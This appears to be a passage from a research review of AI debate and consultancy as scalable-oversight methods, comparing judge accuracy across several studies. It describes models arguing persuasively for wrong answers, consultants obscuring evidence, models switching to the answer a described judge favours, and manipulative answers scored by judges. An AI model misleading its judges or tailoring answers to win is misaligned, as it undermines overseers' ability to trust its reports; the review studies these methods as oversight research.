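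The debaters, most of them from a university debating team, could read the whole story, while the judges saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. The stories were science fiction, so general knowledge was little help. In 91 percent of debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 percent. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. In about half of the consultancy errors, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46 percent of the debate errors, the debater arguing for the right answer had missed an important argument or quotation. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy.

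*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of stories and again paired the right answer with the best distractor. Language models argued, and both models and people judged.

| Judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 28 of a possible 40 points, or 70 percent of the possible gain. If the judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues started at 50 percent accuracy, debate raised it by 34 of a possible 50 points, or 68 percent. The close match is encouraging because one experiment used human debaters and the other used models. But both used the same stories and the same method for choosing the wrong answer, so the match doesn't show what would happen with other wrong answers.

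Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having each one write up to 16 arguments and another model pick the most convincing. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Judges of debates improved because the selection helped debaters arguing for right answers more than those arguing for wrong ones.

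People who had read the story chose the "best distractor," but the judges hadn't read it. The judges may therefore have started at even odds more because they lacked the story than because the distractor was good. The distractor probably mattered more once the arguments began. A wrong answer that tempts an informed reader is likely to have some support in the text that its advocate can quote, while the advocate of a randomly chosen option might find none. If so, these experiments gave dishonest debaters unusually good material, which makes the gains more impressive. However, the researchers kept only questions with an answer that informed readers agreed on, which helps the honest side.

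### A random wrong answer

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine sets of questions. Where a set was multiple-choice, they usually made a two-option version from the right answer and a random wrong one. There were exceptions:

| Questions | Source of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| QuALITY | The pairs that Khan and colleagues had used |
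| GSM8K, school mathematics | A program, written by a model, that gives the wrong result |
| PrOntoQA, logic | The right chain of reasoning with its statements negated |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | The opposite of the right answer |

The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. When models were assigned an answer to defend, judges were generally more accurate with debate than with consultancy. But consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges who always believed the consultant would score 50 percent, even if they could have done much better alone.

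They therefore also compared debate with letting the judge answer directly. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When the debaters and judge had the same information, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better without it.

Random distractors could explain part of this pattern. A strong judge can reject many of them unaided, so debate can correct few of its errors but can still mislead it, as in the bottom row of the invented example. But the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the hidden article, which gives debaters facts to reveal. Kenton and colleagues note that in one test by Khan and colleagues, verified quotations alone helped judges more than quotations with arguments. Some of the benefit on QuALITY may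 therefore come from seeing parts of the text rather than from the debate.

The origin of the wrong answers may also have affected the mistakes that judges made. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, chose the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic, and their wrong answers were altered copies of the correct reasoning. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. The other 12 debates came from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the debater defending the wrong answer won by interpreting the question in its favor. A better opponent might not prevent such a loss, because the answer marked wrong is correct under one interpretation of the question.

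### When the consultant chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues studied open roles, in which the arguing model chooses which answer to defend, by reusing their existing debates and consultancies. They first asked the model each question directly, then kept only the consultancies in which it was defending the answer it had given. For debates, they treated the debater defending that answer as the one who had chosen. The chosen answer was right for 88 percent of questions with a hidden article, 84 percent of text questions without one, and 71 percent of questions with images.

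In open consultancy, judges tended to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were much better at noticing when the chosen answer was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting it when it was right. On the questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate.

An example shows how debate can improve the detection of errors and still lower the total score. Suppose a judge hears a consultant and is right 90 percent of the time when the consultant's answer is right, and 20 percent when it is wrong. Debate changes these figures to 84 and 40 percent. The overall effect depends on how often the defended answer is right:

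| Share of defended answers that are right | Consultancy | Debate | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (assigned roles) | 55.0% | 62.0% | +7.0 points |
| 75% | 72.5% | 73.0% | +0.5 points |
| 88% | 81.6% | 78.7% | −2.9 points |

The judge behaves the same way in every row. Assigning roles makes debate look better because debaters then argue for wrong answers far more often than a capable model would. The extra wrong answers are useful for studying how judges handle errors, but they exaggerate the benefit of debate for someone who consults a model that is usually right. A developer might still prefer debate in the last row, since rewarding a wrong answer during training can teach the model to repeat the mistake.

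Open roles also change which wrong answers the judge sees. When the consultant argued for a wrong answer, judges did worse with open roles than with assigned ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a consultant gets wrong are harder than average, whereas an experimenter assigns wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike.

### People who know that the model is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested human judges with a mixture of this kind. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question a language model, which they knew was right most of the time. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants first read two arguments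 by a model, one for each option.

Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. People who did not read them shifted toward the model's answer by an average of 1.60 nats, enough to take a person from 50 to 83 percent confidence. Those who read both shifted by 1.07 nats, enough to reach 74 percent. Those who read both were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues found this in an unplanned analysis.

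Overall accuracy was 73 percent with the arguments and 69 percent without, and the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved after talking to the model. Neither group did better than the model alone, which scored 75 percent. The model gave three right answers for every wrong one, so any drop in people's accuracy on the right answers cancels out a gain three times as large on the wrong ones.

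In the second study, 106 freelancers read a model's answer to each of 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received the model's list of points to research. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73 percent with it and 74 percent without. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute such results to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In this study people saw the model's choice before they looked for evidence, whereas a debate can hide which of the two answers the model prefers.

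### Defending an answer that the model does not hold

A model that defends an assigned distractor may argue less well than one that has made the mistake itself. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, examined this with moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked four models each question several times, reworded it, and dropped every question on which any model changed its view, which left 145. The models then debated both sides with a weaker model as judge.

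All four models won more often when they defended the view they had already expressed. Assigning sides may therefore make wrong answers too easy to defeat, because models must often defend distractors they would have rejected. A model defending its own mistaken answer could be more likely to mislead the judge. However, this inference comes from questions of opinion, which have no right answers to check the judge's decisions against.

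The reason for this advantage is unclear. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated the ones that opposed the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Judges tended to choose the same side of a question regardless of which models were arguing, in 78 to 86 percent of verdicts on average. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's own opinions mattered a great deal. If the judge and the debaters share opinions, a debater who defends its own view will win more often without arguing any better.

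When the models could choose which answer to defend, they often switched from their own view to the judge's if the researchers described a judge who would disagree with them. The answer a model chooses to defend is therefore the one it predicts will win, which may differ from the answer it would give without a judge.

Conversations between models and people also cast doubt on the idea that truth is easier to defend. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models were equally persuasive for true and false answers when people had little confidence in their own answers. False answers were less persuasive than true ones only when the person was already confident of the truth. The models had no opponent in these conversations, so the results are more relevant to consultancy than to debate.

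### Answers that the debater writes

In all the experiments so far that had right answers, the judge could be sure that one of the two options was correct. There is no such guarantee when a model answers a new question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops the prepared options. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. Another copy, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. This setup doesn't need a distractor, and the judge can reject the only candidate.

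The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. Software could check every solution. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This is fairer than a baseline in which a consultant has to defend an answer it rejects.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which treats right and wrong solutions as equally important. For each of the two classes, the F1 score is

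F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are correct, and R is the share of that class that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 percent of solutions are right and a judge approves everything, its accuracy is 70 percent. Its F1 score is 0.82 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

The last two columns in the table show how often the judge did some checking of its own in a sample of cases where its verdict was correct.

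| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Programs | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
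| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Of the changes in the table, only the gains in the first three rows are statistically clear. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and barely changed its rejection rate for right ones.

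Elasky and colleagues identify a two-part condition that separates the successful pairings from the unsuccessful ones. The critic has to tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does when the judge sees only the problem and the solution, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Because both parts of the condition failed together, the experiment can't show whether either failure alone would prevent a gain. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

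All five models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so the gap between these abilities, a common measure, did not predict where debate would help. Argument after the critic's opening statement also made little difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only that statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases.

The proposer now determines both how often the judge sees a wrong answer and how hard that answer is to detect. When asked only to solve the tasks, these models succeeded on 61 to 74 percent, so wrong solutions were common but made up less than half the total. They were also real mistakes of the kind a developer would want a judge to catch. But the critic is a copy of the proposer and may miss the same mistakes. When critics erred, they usually approved a wrong solution, and then no one argued against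 it. Assigned roles avoid this problem because one side must always argue against the wrong answer.

### Statement pairs that researchers wrote

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote both options themselves. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each. They took each true statement from a reliable source and wrote a false one of similar length and detail. One true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained the existing market. The false statement paired with it is that the government funded early research into such flights and then decided that they weren't viable.

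Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements in assigned roles. Human judges chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant improvement. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The true gain from debate may be smaller than 16 points. Average starting accuracy across all the human experiments was 48.5 percent, so the debate group seems to have started low by chance. People who guess wrong will often guess right when asked again, even without a debate. Measured from 48.5 percent, the gain is 9 points. The group appears from the percentages to have had about 90 judges, so the final figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

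The same statements were much easier for models. Model judges given no instructions about what to believe were correct about 80 percent of the time before the debate, probably because the facts were in their training data.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
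| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. High starting accuracy leaves little room for gains, but it can't explain why Gemma fell to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that small models are too weak to evaluate the arguments. They also instructed some judges to begin with a true or false general belief about the topic, which lowered average starting accuracy to about 50 percent. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly, but not the other judges. This is an imperfect way to create room for improvement, however, because a model playing a mistaken person may differ from one that doesn't know the answer.

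The way the researchers wrote the pairs may have hinted at the right answer. For every topic, the true statements reflect a general belief that scientists have achieved something or are making progress, and the false ones reflect a belief that they haven't. A judge who always trusted in scientific progress would therefore do very well. The human judges evidently weren't doing this at the start, since they scored no better than chance. But a debate could raise their accuracy either by helping them weigh evidence or merely by making them readier to believe in new technology. Testing pairs in which the impressive claim is false would separate the two explanations.

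### An honest alternative for the judge

The second answer can also be a reference for judging the first. *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that look for manipulation, such as invented credentials or false urgency. A judge that sees only one answer has to infer what a more honest answer would look like. The researchers produced one by adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the internal activity of the model that wrote the original. They had tuned the vector on a single example to make honest replies more likely. The judge then read the original and steered answers side by side and scored both for manipulation.

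Steering should change a manipulative answer a lot and an honest one very little, so the comparison should widen the gap between their scores. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen manipulative answer receives a higher manipulation score than a randomly chosen honest one. A judge that guessed would score 0.5. The alternative raised the average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.946 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.859 to 0.929 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

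These averages cover nine of the 13 kinds of manipulation. Eshuijs and colleagues left out the other four because the supposedly honest answers were often manipulative too, or the manipulation was too subtle to detect. The results therefore apply to cases with a fairly clear difference between honest and manipulative answers.

The added answer sometimes made judges worse. On manipulation, the smallest judge, GPT-4.1 nano, fell from 0.813 to 0.730. On flattering comments about poems, which GPT-4.1 could already recognise, GPT-4.1 fell from 0.957 to 0.907, while GPT-4.1 nano improved from 0.709 to 0.848. The added answer helps when the judge is missing something and can use the comparison. These declines show that a second answer can worsen the judge's assessment of the original, although Eshuijs and colleagues argue that unsuccessful steering leaves that assessment intact because the steered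 answer never reaches the user.

### The experiment that is missing

Few experiments change who writes the answer options while keeping the question, the judge and the protocol fixed. Michael and colleagues used tempting distractors about a story the judge couldn't see, while Elasky and colleagues used a model's own solutions to problems the judge could see. The 2026 experiment used pairs of statements written by the researchers about facts that people mostly didn't know and models mostly did. Any of these features could explain a difference between the results, as could the three years of progress in models between the first and last experiments.

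QuALITY would suit a direct test of how the choice of distractor affects debate, because every question has three distractors and readers have already marked the most tempting one. Researchers could run the same debate with each distractor in turn, using judges who had not seen the question, and record how often those judges were right without arguments. If debate closed a similar share of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy each time, the choice of distractor would matter mainly because it sets the baseline. If debate raised accuracy with tempting distractors and lowered it with absurd ones, the average gain would depend on how many of each the option writer supplied.

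A fourth version could use a wrong answer that the debating model gave when asked the question without options. Comparing this answer with an exam writer's distractor on the same question would show whether a model defends its own mistake more persuasively than someone else's distractor. Using the same question would also remove the problem in the open-role comparison, where the questions with wrong answers were probably harder than the rest.
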